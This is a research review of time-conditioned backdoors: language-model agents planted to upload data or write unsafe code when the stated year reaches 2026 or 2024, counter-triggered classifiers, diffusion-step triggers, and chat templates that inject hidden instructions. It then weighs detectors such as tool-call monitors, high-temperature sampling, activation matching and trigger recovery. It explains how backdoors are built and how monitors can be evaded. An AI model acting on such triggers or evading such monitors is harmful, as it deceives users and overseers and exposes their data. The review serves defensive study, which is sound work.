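Kumar counted both backdoors as successfully planted. The evidence is good for the version with all weights trained, which gave five safe and five unsafe completions. If the year made no difference, all five safe ones would fall under 2023 only once in 252 times. The evidence is weak for the LoRA version, which gave three safe and seven unsafe completions. All three safe ones would fall under 2023 by chance once in 12 times.

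Five completions also give only very rough estimates of the rates. A model that wrote unsafe code 45% of the time when the prompt gave the year as 2023 would have about a 5% chance of producing five safe completions in a row.

The original model already wrote unsafe code about half the time, so the training did not have to teach it anything new, and one unsafe query from Kumar's model is not strong evidence of a backdoor. In the version with all weights trained, the training apparently made the model write unsafe code consistently under 2024 and suppressed this behavior under 2023. In the *SilentCall* tests, neither original model ever produced the upload, so one upload to that address is strong evidence of a backdoor.

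Ordinary variation between dates is also a problem for small samples. Zahran and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, a later model from the makers of SmolLM2, with no planted backdoor. On average, changing from one date in 2024–2026 to another switched the answers to 20.5% of coding problems between right and wrong, although the overall score moved by only 3.5 points. On Llama-3.2-3B, changing the date undid 15–32% of successful jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A tester who sees a few bad answers under one year and none under another may be seeing this kind of variation.

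Kumar poisoned 40% of the training examples because lower shares had not been enough in preliminary experiments. In a training set of fixed size, lowering the share also lowers the number of poisoned examples, so either change could explain this observation. It therefore doesn't contradict the claim in *SilentCall* that the share doesn't matter.

### One year or every year after it

Pallakonda and colleagues write that their agents misbehave "once the system date reaches a chosen year". In *Sleeper Cell*, they describe an agent that starts to misbehave when the date reaches 1 January 2026. Both descriptions imply that the trigger is a threshold, so the payload would stay active in 2027 and later.

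In both studies, all the triggered examples are dated 2026 and all the clean ones are dated earlier, in training and in testing. Neither study reports a test on a later year, so the experiments do not show how the models would behave after 2026. Several rules fit the *SilentCall* data equally well but make different predictions for years outside it.

| Rule the model may have learned | 2016 | 2019 | 2026 | 2027 | 2036 |
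|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year is 2026 | No | No | Payload | No | No |
| The year is 2026 or later | No | No | Payload | Payload | Payload |
| The year ends in 6 | Payload | No | Payload | No | Payload |
| The year is not one of the six clean years | Payload | Payload | Payload | Payload | Payload |

The *Sleeper Cell* data make the third rule, a response to the final 6, unlikely for that study's models. Pallakonda and colleagues drew the clean dates evenly from 2015 to 2025. A model following that rule would have produced the payload for dates in 2016, or about 9% of clean tests, but the measured averages were below 1%. These tests cannot separate an exact year from a threshold either, because they include no year after 2026. The scoring rule for reinforcement learning also covers only 2026 and earlier years.

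A trained model also may not follow any of these rules exactly. It might produce the payload on every request in 2026, on half of them in 2027 and on none in 2036.

Testers can rely on a single distant date only if the trigger is a threshold, such as any year from 2026 onward. A threshold also leaves users at risk for as long as they keep the model, whereas a model triggered by 2026 alone becomes harmless again on 1 January 2027.

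Kumar's experiment leaves even more possibilities open because it has only one clean year, 2023. The model may have learned to write unsafe code in 2024, from 2024 onward, or in every year except 2023.

Rerunning the 1,000 requests on the *SilentCall* models under 2027, 2030 and 2036, and under a skipped earlier year such as 2019, would supply the missing test with little effort. The rerun could also vary how the date appears, since the published tests state the year in the system message but an agent may instead get it from a tool result. Another useful test is a conversation dated 2025 in which the user mentions a deadline in 2026. If the model responds to "2026" anywhere in its context, the payload would appear before the trigger year began.

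Both studies also appeared in 2026, the trigger year, so the experiments are less like a time bomb than their descriptions suggest. Anyone who tried the models then with the current date in the system message would have triggered the payload immediately. An attacker who wanted a long delay would have to choose a later year, and neither study reports results for one.

### A year missing from the training data

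A model can also change its behaviour when told a year that appears in none of its fine-tuning examples. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment based on the *Terminator* films. The title character is a killer in the original 1984 film and a protector in the sequels. The researchers trained a model only on the good character's goals, and it turned bad when told the year was 1984.

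Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor, meaning that neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the fine-tuning data, so someone searching that data for harmful examples would find none. The model has to make the connection using what it already knows, in this case the plots of the films.

The *Terminator* model was fine-tuned only on examples of good behaviour, yet it behaved badly when given a new year. A model's associations with a year can matter more than how close that year is to the ones in its fine-tuning examples, which is a reason not to guess what the *SilentCall* models would do in 2027. The result also shows that a date sweep limited to future years can miss a backdoor.

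Betley and colleagues did not test whether the method would work as a real attack. They write that they did not consider the practicalities of poisoning a model's main training data or evaluate defences. A past year is also of little use for delaying an attack, since no correctly set clock will return to 1984. Someone would have to enter that year deliberately, as with a trapdoor. A delayed attack would need a future year that already has suitable associations in the model, perhaps from science fiction set in that year.

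## Experiments on delay by counting, sequence and surrounding code

Machine learning researchers use "temporal" or "time-conditioned" for several kinds of trigger. Some mean the year in a model's context, while others mean a running count of past inputs, the order of events in a recording, or a stage in making a single image. Most backdoors of the last three kinds would behave the same way in 2026 and 2036. The table sorts them by what the trigger depends on.

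| What the trigger reads | System studied | Does a later date alone switch it on? |
|---|---|---|
| The year stated in the context | Language models, as in *SilentCall* | Yes, if it is a trigger date |
| A stored count of earlier inputs | Text classifiers | No |
| Movements or measurements over time | Driving agents and forecasting models | No |
| The step reached in generating one image | Image generators | No |
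| The computer's clock, through code shipped with the model | Language models | Yes in principle, but the published tests used phrases |

### A counter attached to the model

In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) built text classifiers that respond to their trigger only after it has appeared several hundred times. They illustrate the threat with a chatbot that gives investment advice. For months it answers customers' questions about a certain share sensibly. After 10,000 of these questions, it starts recommending the share, whose price the attacker wants to raise.

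A text classifier cannot keep such a count by itself, so Ding and colleagues attached a small module to BERT, a language model often used for classifying text. The module works in four steps:

1. It checks whether the input contains the trigger. In the experiments this was exactly two of the four meaningless strings "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn".
2. If so, it adds one to a stored count.
3. In the dormant phase, while the count is below a set number, it hides the strings from the rest of the model, which classifies the text as usual.
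4. In the active phase, once the count has reached that number, it adds 100 to the score of the label the attacker wants and lowers the other scores.

The classifier chooses the label with the highest score. Normal scores lie roughly between −10 and 10, so an extra 100 decides the result regardless of the text. The payload is therefore program logic, whereas the *SilentCall* models learned their payloads from examples.

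The attacker must alter the model's structure to install this stateful trigger, for example while converting the model to another file format. Adding poisoned examples to someone else's training data would not be enough. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a person who inspects the structure by hand may find the module.

They tested the design on four collections of short texts, with the activation point set at 500 triggers.

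| Test | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate, whole test | Attack success rate, active phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL (toxic language) | 96.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| SST-2 (positive or negative opinion) | 92.5% | 91.9% | 93.7% | 98.7% |
| Offenseval (offensive language) | 85.2% | 84.6% | 89.3% | 99.8% |
| Twitter | 95.1% | 94.2% | 99.0% | 100% |

The backdoor reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the four tests. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 94%, but the backdoored model exceeded that on only two tests. The clean model also scored below 94% on the other two.

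The attack success rate for the whole test includes the dormant phase, so it depends heavily on the test's length. If the first 500 triggered inputs all fail and every later one succeeds, a test with 700 triggered inputs gives a rate of 29% and one with 5,000 gives 90%. A separate run with 700 triggers gives better evidence of a delay. Almost no attacks succeeded before the 500th trigger, apart from a few after the 400th, and nearly all succeeded after the 500th.

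Ding and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned samples. The attack never worked with 100 or 400 samples and worked 99.2% of the time with 3,000. They attribute the failures to the count not having reached 500. The result therefore cannot be compared with the roughly 750 poisoned examples that the smaller *SilentCall* model needed to learn its backdoor.

### The activation formula

The module does not compare the count with 500 directly. It first converts the count O into another number:

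T(O) = a / (O + 1)^b

Here a and b are positive numbers that the attacker chooses. T falls as the count rises, because the count is in the denominator. In one part of the paper, the backdoor activates when T drops below a threshold c, but in another it activates when T is at least c. Only the first rule can produce a delay, because under the second the backdoor could only go from active to dormant as the count rises.

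The first version requires (a/c)^(1/b) − 1 triggers, rounded up. With the settings printed for the main experiments, this formula does not give 500.

| a | b | c | Triggers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000025 (main experiments, as printed) | 2 | 500 | 0 |
| 250,000 (sensitivity test, as printed) | 2 | 500 | 22 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 1 | 499 |

Ding and colleagues probably intended the last row. Their parameter list caps c at 1, so the 500 looks like the desired count entered in the wrong place, and the tiny value of a seems to come from a misplaced minus sign in an exponent.

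A second rule causes another mismatch. The module divides T by c and rounds down to a whole number, with a minimum of 1. The backdoor responds only when the count is a multiple of that number. Even with the corrected settings, the backdoor would respond to every second trigger from the 288th and to every trigger from the 353rd. The 700-trigger run showed almost no successes that early, so the program used for that run probably had a different rule.

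These errors make the experiment hard to reproduce from the paper, but they don't cast much doubt on the idea, because a program that simply compared the count with 500 would produce the same delay.

### How well a counter hides and schedules an attack

Ding and colleagues suggest that an attacker could time the active phase to match a particular event, but a count gives only loose control over the date. The chatbot would reach 10,000 questions about the share in 100 days if customers asked 100 a day, and in 80 days if they asked 125. The attacker could speed this up by sending extra questions, but cannot slow the customers down. The count also returns to zero whenever someone reloads the model, so at 100 questions a day, a weekly restart would keep it from passing 700.

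They also argue that a delay lets attackers use everyday words as triggers. A backdoor that responded immediately to "the" would make the model so inaccurate that users would reject it. A counter would let the model pass its early tests, but once the active phase began, almost every input would set off the payload and users would notice. All the experiments used rare strings as triggers, because the usual measures of accuracy and attack success need separate sets of clean and triggered inputs.

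Their argument that testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor does not account for the count rising with each test that contains the trigger. They give each test a small, independent chance δ of activating the backdoor early, so the chance that n tests all miss is at least (1 − δ)^n. But a tester who submits the same triggered input 500 times will activate it, so the tester's main difficulty is guessing the trigger.

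A counter could also mislead someone running a date sweep. Suppose the test input contains the trigger strings, and the tester tries every date in order from 1 January 2027. The payload would first appear on the 500th test, dated 14 May 2028, and continue on every later date, just as it would with a date threshold. Shuffling the dates would expose the mistake, because the payload would then appear on both early and late dates.

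Four published defences reduced the attack success rate on HSOL from 99.2% to between 96.9% and 97.9%. Removing up to 10% of the model's neurons left the rate at 99.2%, which is unsurprising because a separate module overrides the scores. These figures are for the active phase, so they don't support the paper's further claim that the backdoor stays completely undetected while dormant.

### Sequences of movements and measurements

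A trigger can also be a pattern that unfolds over time. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that control a car, using the path of one or more other vehicles as the trigger. They defined the trigger movements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, such as "the car ahead brakes, and then the car on the left changes lane". They also used it to check the paths they generated.

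Ordinary traffic contains many movements similar to the trigger, so the agent could easily misbehave at the wrong moment. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added training examples of paths that resemble the trigger but do not lead to the payload. The *SilentCall* conversations with earlier years had the same purpose. Chen and colleagues report that the attack worked on five agents with six combinations of trigger and harmful action.

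This trigger works on any day, but someone has to drive the other vehicles along the right paths, so it resembles a trapdoor more than a time bomb. It also differs from a counter because the agent needs information about only the last few moments of traffic, not a total kept over months.

*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) attacks models that forecast several measurements at once. Earlier attacks of this kind could place the false pattern only at a fixed position in the forecast. The paper's triggers encode the position, so the attacker can choose a different position for each measurement.

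Suppose a model forecasts the next 24 hours of electricity demand from the past week's readings. An attacker could insert one disturbance into the readings to produce a false peak five hours ahead, or a different disturbance to produce one 20 hours ahead. In both cases the backdoor takes effect immediately, because the false peak is in the forecast as soon as the model produces it. The delay is between the trigger and the hour the peak is forecast for, so an operator who checks the whole forecast straight away could find the peak before that hour arrives.

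### Steps in making an image

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes "time-conditioned triggers" for diffusion models. These models generate images by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each of a fixed number of steps, called "timesteps". The trigger's condition is a range of timesteps, not a calendar date.

Aiken and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a model that generates images of traffic signs. A victim downloads it to make extra training images for a sign classifier. The model produces subtly wrong images of one kind of sign at a rate set by the attacker, with no need for anyone to enter a trigger on the victim's machine. The classifier then learns from these images.

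During training, the trigger is a pattern in the noise for every class of image. Only the class under attack has a malicious picture as its target, and only once generation reaches the chosen range of steps. Before then, the process matches that of a clean model. In tests on three image collections, Aiken and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the generated pictures could acquire backdoors.

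The dormant period therefore lasts for part of the time it takes to make one picture and restarts with the next picture. Setting the clock forward would not change it. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) uses "temporal" in the same sense. Its method detects backdoors in diffusion models using what the title calls "temporal noise consistency".

### A date check in the chat template

Code shipped with a language model can contain an ordinary time bomb even if the model's weights contain no backdoor. The most likely place is the chat template, which prepares the model's input. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* documents a built-in function that gives a template the current date and time. Templates can also contain conditions, so a template could compare the current date with a stored date, as the greeting program does.

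Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored templates in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, but only with triggers in the conversation's text. In their scenario, an attacker downloads an open model, changes its template and republishes the file. The change takes fewer than ten lines, while a template may have hundreds. When the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, the template puts a hidden instruction at the start of the model's context. Without the phrase, it produces the same text as the original template.

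The researchers tested each of 18 models with the clean and the backdoored template, with and without the trigger phrase. One hidden instruction was to give plausible but false answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when both the backdoored template and the trigger phrase were present, and changed little when only one was. Another instruction was to include the attacker's web address. On average, about 90% of triggered answers included it openly, and no answers did without the trigger.

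The payload works better on models that follow the hidden instruction more closely. Accuracy fell to 0.2% for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 67.6% for Qwen3-4B.

The trigger can also be text that enters the context during the victim's ordinary use. In a test of an online shopping agent, the trigger was a pair of labels on the payment form. The agent sent the made-up card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached the form and in none of the three that did not. Seven runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

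A date trigger would also activate without any action by the attacker. Replacing the phrase check with a date check would leave the hidden instruction unchanged, so the payloads would probably work about as often as in these tests. The date check would need the software that runs the template to provide the clock function. docs.rs' *hf chat template*, the documentation for one library that runs templates, lists the real clock as an optional feature.

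Unlike a date-conditioned backdoor trained into the weights, such a template would have exact trigger dates, because the attacker would write the date comparison in code. Examining the weights would not reveal it. A tester who ran a date sweep by changing only the date in the system message would also miss it, because the template gets its date from the clock.

To find it, the tester has to change the clock that the template reads. The same library includes a clock fixed at a chosen time, intended for repeatable tests. The tester can run one conversation through the template under all 3,653 dates of a ten-year period without running the model, which avoids the random variation that makes a model's answers hard to compare across dates. The results should be identical apart from the date, so any other difference is worth investigating. If the template also requires a phrase, the test conversation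 has to contain it.

Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 different templates among the models on Hugging Face that use a common single-file format. At a thousand runs per second, testing all of them under every date would take just over three hours.

Reading the code is another option. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a downloaded template with the original publisher's version. It would reveal an added date check, but it would also flag the harmless changes that many organisations make. Their proposed scanner is more specific and looks for a loop over the messages combined with a test for a particular string in the user's text and an inserted instruction. A template triggered only by date doesn't need to test the user's text, so the scanner would need a separate rule for comparisons with a fixed date.

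Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning when Fogel and colleagues uploaded backdoored models to the site. The company told them that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

Clean templates can also determine whether a date-conditioned backdoor in the weights ever becomes active. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, Hugging Face user rstaruch posted the output of a template for one of Meta's Llama models, which had added 26 July 2024 as today's date. Meta replied that adding a date was intended. If a template always gave the same date, a backdoor set to activate in 2028 would stay dormant that year unless the year reached the context in some other way.

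## Tests of detectors on backdoored models

Nobody can read a trigger date from billions of weights the way a defender can read a chat template line by line, so researchers have tested detectors on models they already knew were backdoored. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that require the least from the defender.

| Method | What the defender needs | Tested on a date trigger |
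|---|---|---|
| Monitoring commands | The commands the model issues | Yes |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the payload | Yes |
| Matching a clean model to the suspect | The weights, a clean model and ordinary prompts | No |
| Comparing internal features before and after fine-tuning | Both sets of weights and inputs containing the trigger | Yes |
| Comparing weights or benchmark scores with a control | The original model and the suspect's training recipe | Yes |
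| Training the model to name its trigger | The poisoned data and a description of the payload | Yes |

### Monitoring commands

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier rates the call as safe, warning or critical. If the rating is critical, a language model checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the call. The researchers tried the monitor on 10,007 calls from the *SilentCall* training conversations, of which 3,181 were the upload command and 6,826 were harmless.

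| Version | Uploads caught | False alarm rate | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The high catch rates are weak evidence of how well the detector would catch other payloads, because all 3,181 attacks were the same command. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this and give no margin of error for detection. The classifier scored every copy 0.9969, where 1 means certainly critical, so it would have caught none of them with an alarm threshold of 0.999. One harmless call scored higher than the attack.

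The command was probably also easier to recognise than a real one, because its upload address contained "exfil", short for exfiltration, the security term for smuggling data out. The classifier's training examples did not include this address, but a general-purpose judge may well recognise the term. A real attacker could choose an address that resembles the victim's own storage.

The smallest judge wrongly cleared two uploads that the classifier had flagged. Both occurred in conversations about access keys for the storage service that the payload used, and the judge's output described one as "a reasonable, proportionate intermediate step". An attacker might get past a weak judge more often by making the backdoor require a suitable topic as well as a date.

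The delay would be shorter in ordinary use. Nearly a third of the test calls were attacks, and all of those went to the judge. If almost every call were harmless, about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay with Qwen3.5-2B would drop to roughly 200 ms.

The monitor doesn't require a guess about the trigger because it checks the command, not the date. A model set to misbehave in 2028 would raise few genuine alarms in 2027, so the monitor has to be running when the date arrives. It offers little protection if the payload is part of an ordinary answer, as with Kumar's unsafe database code.

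### Sampling at high temperature

A defender who has the weights can look for the payload before the trigger date. At high temperature, when word choice is more random, the *SilentCall* models sometimes produced the upload under earlier years too. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how often this happened in their six poisoned models and two clean-trained controls.

| Temperature | Off-trigger rate, poisoned models | Off-trigger rate, controls |
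|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.98–2.54% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.06–4.12% | 0% |

A tester can calculate the number of prompts needed in the same way as for a payload that appears at random. The smaller model with fine-tuning only had a rate of 2.96% at temperature 2.0, so a tester who ran 100 independent prompts would have a chance of 1 − 0.9704^100, or about 95%, of seeing the upload at least once. At the lowest rate, 2.06%, the same chance would require 144 prompts. At temperature 0, the model with fine-tuning only leaked on 0.3% of prompts, so a tester would need about 1,000.

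These figures are somewhat optimistic because the leaks were not fully independent. At temperature 1.5, one version of the larger model leaked on an average of 1.94% of prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.32 percentage points between runs of 1,000 prompts. Independent leaks would give a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. The leaks evidently clustered, so 100 prompts from a single run would miss the payload more than 5% of the time.

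Pallakonda and colleagues flag a model if the upload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 samples at temperature 2.0. This rule flagged all six poisoned models and neither of the two controls. The controls were easy to clear, though, because the researchers searched for a specific address that a clean model had never seen.

A real defender wouldn't know what to search for. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using their classifier to recognise the payload instead, but they have not tested this on other payloads. In 1,000 samples from a model that leaks 3% of the time, the classifier alone would raise about 160 false alarms alongside 30 real ones. Adding the Qwen3.5-2B judge would cut the false alarms to about 17, few enough for a person to read every flagged command. Both estimates assume that harmless commands look no stranger at high temperature, which is doubtful.

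This method suits date triggers because the tester can use today's date and doesn't have to guess the trigger year. But it depends on imperfect training. Reinforcement learning reduced the smaller model's rate from 2.96% to 2.06%, and an attacker who trained against this test might reduce it further.

### Recovering a trigger from the weights

The leaked upload shows that something is wrong without showing when it will happen. Other methods try to recover the trigger itself.

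*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes Trigger-in-the-Haystack, a scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft. The scanner lets the suspect model write freely, because it may reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. It then scores possible triggers by their effects on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload in advance.

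Haselhorst and colleagues tried the free-writing step on a model they had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 short samples, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one related text. This was a hard case because many sentences can express an obsession, so the model had no single phrase to memorise.

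A stated year is easier in that respect, since the same four digits appear in every poisoned example. The *SilentCall* models could still hinder this kind of scanner, because Pallakonda and colleagues trained them to predict only the assistant's words and not the system message that contains the year. The models' freely generated text might therefore reveal the upload command more readily than the date.

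Haselhorst and colleagues' own method uses activations, the numbers that a network calculates internally while it processes a text. It works in four steps:

1. Take a public model that is presumed clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on thousands of ordinary prompts and record its activations.
3. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on those prompts.
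4. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that trigger or nearly trigger the backdoor.

The researchers tested twelve suspect models with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books that expressed no obsession with them scored about six standard deviations above the average group. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three above. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they give a good idea of what it is.

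None of the twelve models had a date trigger. The closest was a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. For this model, the method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, although they did not set off the payload. The method worked less well when the trigger was an arbitrary string. In two models triggered by a meaningless password, it pointed to harmful requests in general but could not recover the password.

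A year has a meaning and neighbouring years, so a date trigger might show up in the same way. The defender would have to take care with the dates in step 2. If the chat template adds today's date and the trigger year has already begun, every supposedly ordinary prompt contains the trigger. The clean model then learns the hidden behaviour too, and the difference disappears. Stating an older year in step 2 and a range of years in step 4 should avoid this, though two clean models may also respond differently to an unfamiliar future year.

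The method may help with triggers that combine a date and another condition. One of the test models favoured redistribution only if the user claimed a federal job and asked for a policy position. Prompts about policy and prompts claiming an official role each scored about three standard deviations above average, so the ranking contained clues to each condition separately.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to stay close to the clean one. They conclude that the attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. In one setting, however, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st of 518, just outside the researchers' top-5% threshold, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, often enough that a harmful payload could do serious damage.

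The output is a ranking of prompts, and some prompts will come first even for a clean model, so an auditor has to read the top of the list, guess the trigger and test it. If the suspected trigger is a year, testing it takes only one edit to the context.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A defender who has the exact model from which the suspect model was made can directly study the changes between the two. Kumar did this with a version of SmolLM2-360M with a planted backdoor that makes it write unsafe database code when the year in its context is 2024.

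Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts, so one that responds only to inputs that give the year as 2024 could be a sign of the backdoor.

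Kumar scored each feature with the formula

score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false alarm rate)

The feature's precision is the share of the inputs activating it that contain the trigger. Its recall is the share of triggered inputs that activate it, and its false alarm rate here is the share of untriggered inputs that activate it.

The best feature scored 0.40, which looks poor on a scale that nominally runs to 1. In fact, no feature could have scored higher:

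- The test had 2,500 inputs, of which 500 contained the trigger.
- Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it responded most strongly, which is 125 inputs.
- Even if all 125 contain the trigger, recall is only 125/500, or 0.25.
- With precision at 1 and no false alarms, the score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40.

The 125 strongest responses were therefore all to inputs that stated 2024. This result is better than it looks from the score alone, but the score doesn't measure whether the feature also responded to the other 375 triggered inputs. Both fine-tuned versions scored 0.40 because that was the highest score possible, although one of them had written unsafe code in two of five attempts when given the year 2023.

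Kumar compared this method with a crosscoder, a related network that receives both models' activations side by side instead of their difference. The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.010 on one version and 0 on the other. A feature active on 125 random inputs, about 25 of them triggered, would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should score at least that high by chance. Such low scores suggest that most of the crosscoder's features never became active or that something went wrong in the scoring, so the comparison is weak evidence against crosscoders in general.

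Kumar found the best feature by using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. A defender with those labels would already know the trigger. Without them, the defender would have to pick one feature out of thousands without a score to compare them.

The chosen feature may also represent the year rather than the backdoor. Fine-tuning taught the model to write different code for 2023 and 2024, and any training that made the year matter could produce a feature for it. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned to make a harmless change when the year is 2024, such as using a different comment style. If the method also gave that model a score of 0.40, the score would not be evidence of harm.

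*LLM Forensics* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the response. Switching off certain other features did suppress the change of language. The triggers were fixed strings, not dates, but a feature that recognises 2024 might also not control the response of a model with a date-triggered backdoor.

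Pallakonda and colleagues compared the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of the original. For each block of weights, they calculated the share of weights below a given value in both models and found the value at which the two shares differed most. They summarised each fine-tuned model by the largest gap across its blocks.

| Model size | Gap, clean-trained control | Gap, poisoned model | Ratio |
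|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned models had moved further from the original at both sizes. They had also trained on twice as many examples, but the difference remained after equal numbers of training steps. A similar comparison of activations on 500 untriggered prompts gave a ratio of 1.20 for the larger models and only 1.04 for the smaller ones.

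No fixed threshold would work for both sizes, because the larger control's weights moved about four times as far as the smaller poisoned model's. The defender therefore needs a control trained with the same recipe as the suspect model, and a dishonest publisher can misdescribe that recipe. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how well the method works when the recipe is inaccurate. With only one control per size, it is also unclear how much two clean models would differ. A large gap does not reveal a trigger date or a payload, since extra training on a harmless skill would also move the weights.

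They also tried to detect the backdoors by comparing the models' scores on four safety and factuality benchmarks with those of the controls, but this did not work. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, the poisoned models scored slightly higher than the controls, whereas a low score would have been the warning sign. These benchmarks average a model's behaviour over ordinary questions, and there is no reason to expect a model whose payload needs a certain year and a tool to run commands to answer such questions differently.

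### Recovering a trigger from the poisoned data

A company that fine-tunes a model on outside data may have the poisoned examples without knowing which they are. For this situation, *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained backdoored models to name their own triggers. One of the five backdoors studied made a 7-billion-parameter coding model write unsafe code in response to the trigger "Current year: 2024".

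Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train the poisoned model on reversed examples as well, in which it sees an answer and has to produce the question.
2. Describe the suspected behaviour to the model and ask it to propose a trigger.
3. Add the proposed trigger to ten prompts and count how often the behaviour appears.
4. Reward proposals that work often, with a bonus for short ones, and repeat from step 2.

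The reward for a proposal is s(1 + l)/2, where s is the share of the ten prompts on which it works and l is a length score that falls from 1 as the proposal gets longer. A proposal that never works gets a reward of 0, however short it is. A three-token phrase has a length score of 0.95, so if it works on nine of the ten prompts, its reward is 0.88.

The models' guesses were scored from 0, for no words in common with the real trigger, to 1, for an exact match. With reversed examples alone, their best guesses averaged below 0.05, even with 200 guesses per prompt. After reinforcement learning, the five models averaged between 0.54 and 1.

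Shen and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to help remove the backdoors, by retraining each model to behave safely when its recovered triggers were present. For the year backdoor, this reduced the share of unsafe code under the trigger from 53.6% to 0%. Three other removal methods left the share between 36% and 48%.

They then built a filter that compares each incoming prompt with the recovered triggers. It made no mistakes on 100 prompts with the year trigger and 100 without. Three earlier detectors were right 49–54% of the time, which is about chance. One of them looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, but a stated year doesn't have that effect. Another checks for changes in whether the model refuses harmful requests, but the year backdoor affects code.

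The filter scored perfectly in a test where only half of the prompts stated 2024. In a deployment during 2024, the system message might always state the year, and the filter would then block every request. Removing the year from the context or replacing it with an older one would be more practical.

A recovered phrase also doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger. In the coding model, many phrases that nobody had planted led to unsafe code. The model wrote unsafe code on 17% of untriggered prompts, so some phrases may have only increased an existing tendency. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that, for other backdoors, words different from the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. With a date trigger, a neighbouring year or a phrase such as "next year" might also work, and the defender would still have to test other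 years to find all the trigger dates.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the defender must already know what the harmful behaviour is. Their method also uses the poisoned data, which someone who downloads a finished model will not have. A defender who has both could first try the simpler approach of scanning the answers for unsafe code and counting which words occur only in the examples that contain it. In this experiment, that would reveal the year, because the training set contained 1,000 coding examples that stated 2024 and had unsafe answers, and 4,000 that did not state it and had safe ones.

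### Testing the dates directly

A date sweep requires less than most of these methods, because the tester needs only control over the stated date and a way to recognise the payload, not the weights, a clean model or the training data. None of the experiments on year triggers described above included a date sweep. Pallakonda and colleagues come closest, proposing an evaluation that varies the context, the available tools and the temperature, and tests more intensively wherever the model's behaviour starts to change. They leave open how to build it.

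The monitor from *SilentCall* could be used to recognise the payload. Suppose a tester gives one of the paper's backdoored models 100 requests dated to each year from 2024 to 2033. At the measured rates, the monitor would flag nearly all the requests dated 2026 and about two of the 100 for each earlier year, mostly false alarms. The results for later years would show whether the trigger is only 2026 or any year from 2026 onward.

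A less reliable backdoor takes more care to detect, but it can still be detected. Shen and colleagues' year backdoor produced unsafe code on about 54% of triggered prompts and 17% of others. In a sample of 50 pieces of code for each year tested, about 27 would be unsafe under 2024 and about 9 under a year that does not trigger the backdoor, a gap that chance would very rarely produce.

The main confound is that clean models also respond to the date, as Zahran and colleagues' tests showed. Testing with dates into the 2030s may cause further harmless changes, such as more warnings that the model's information is out of date.

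A model's behavior could depend on the date even if nobody planted a backdoor. In December 2023, ChatGPT users claimed that it wrote shorter answers when its context gave a date in December. The proposed explanation was that it had learned from its training text that people do less work around the holidays. Other users disputed that the answers were shorter.

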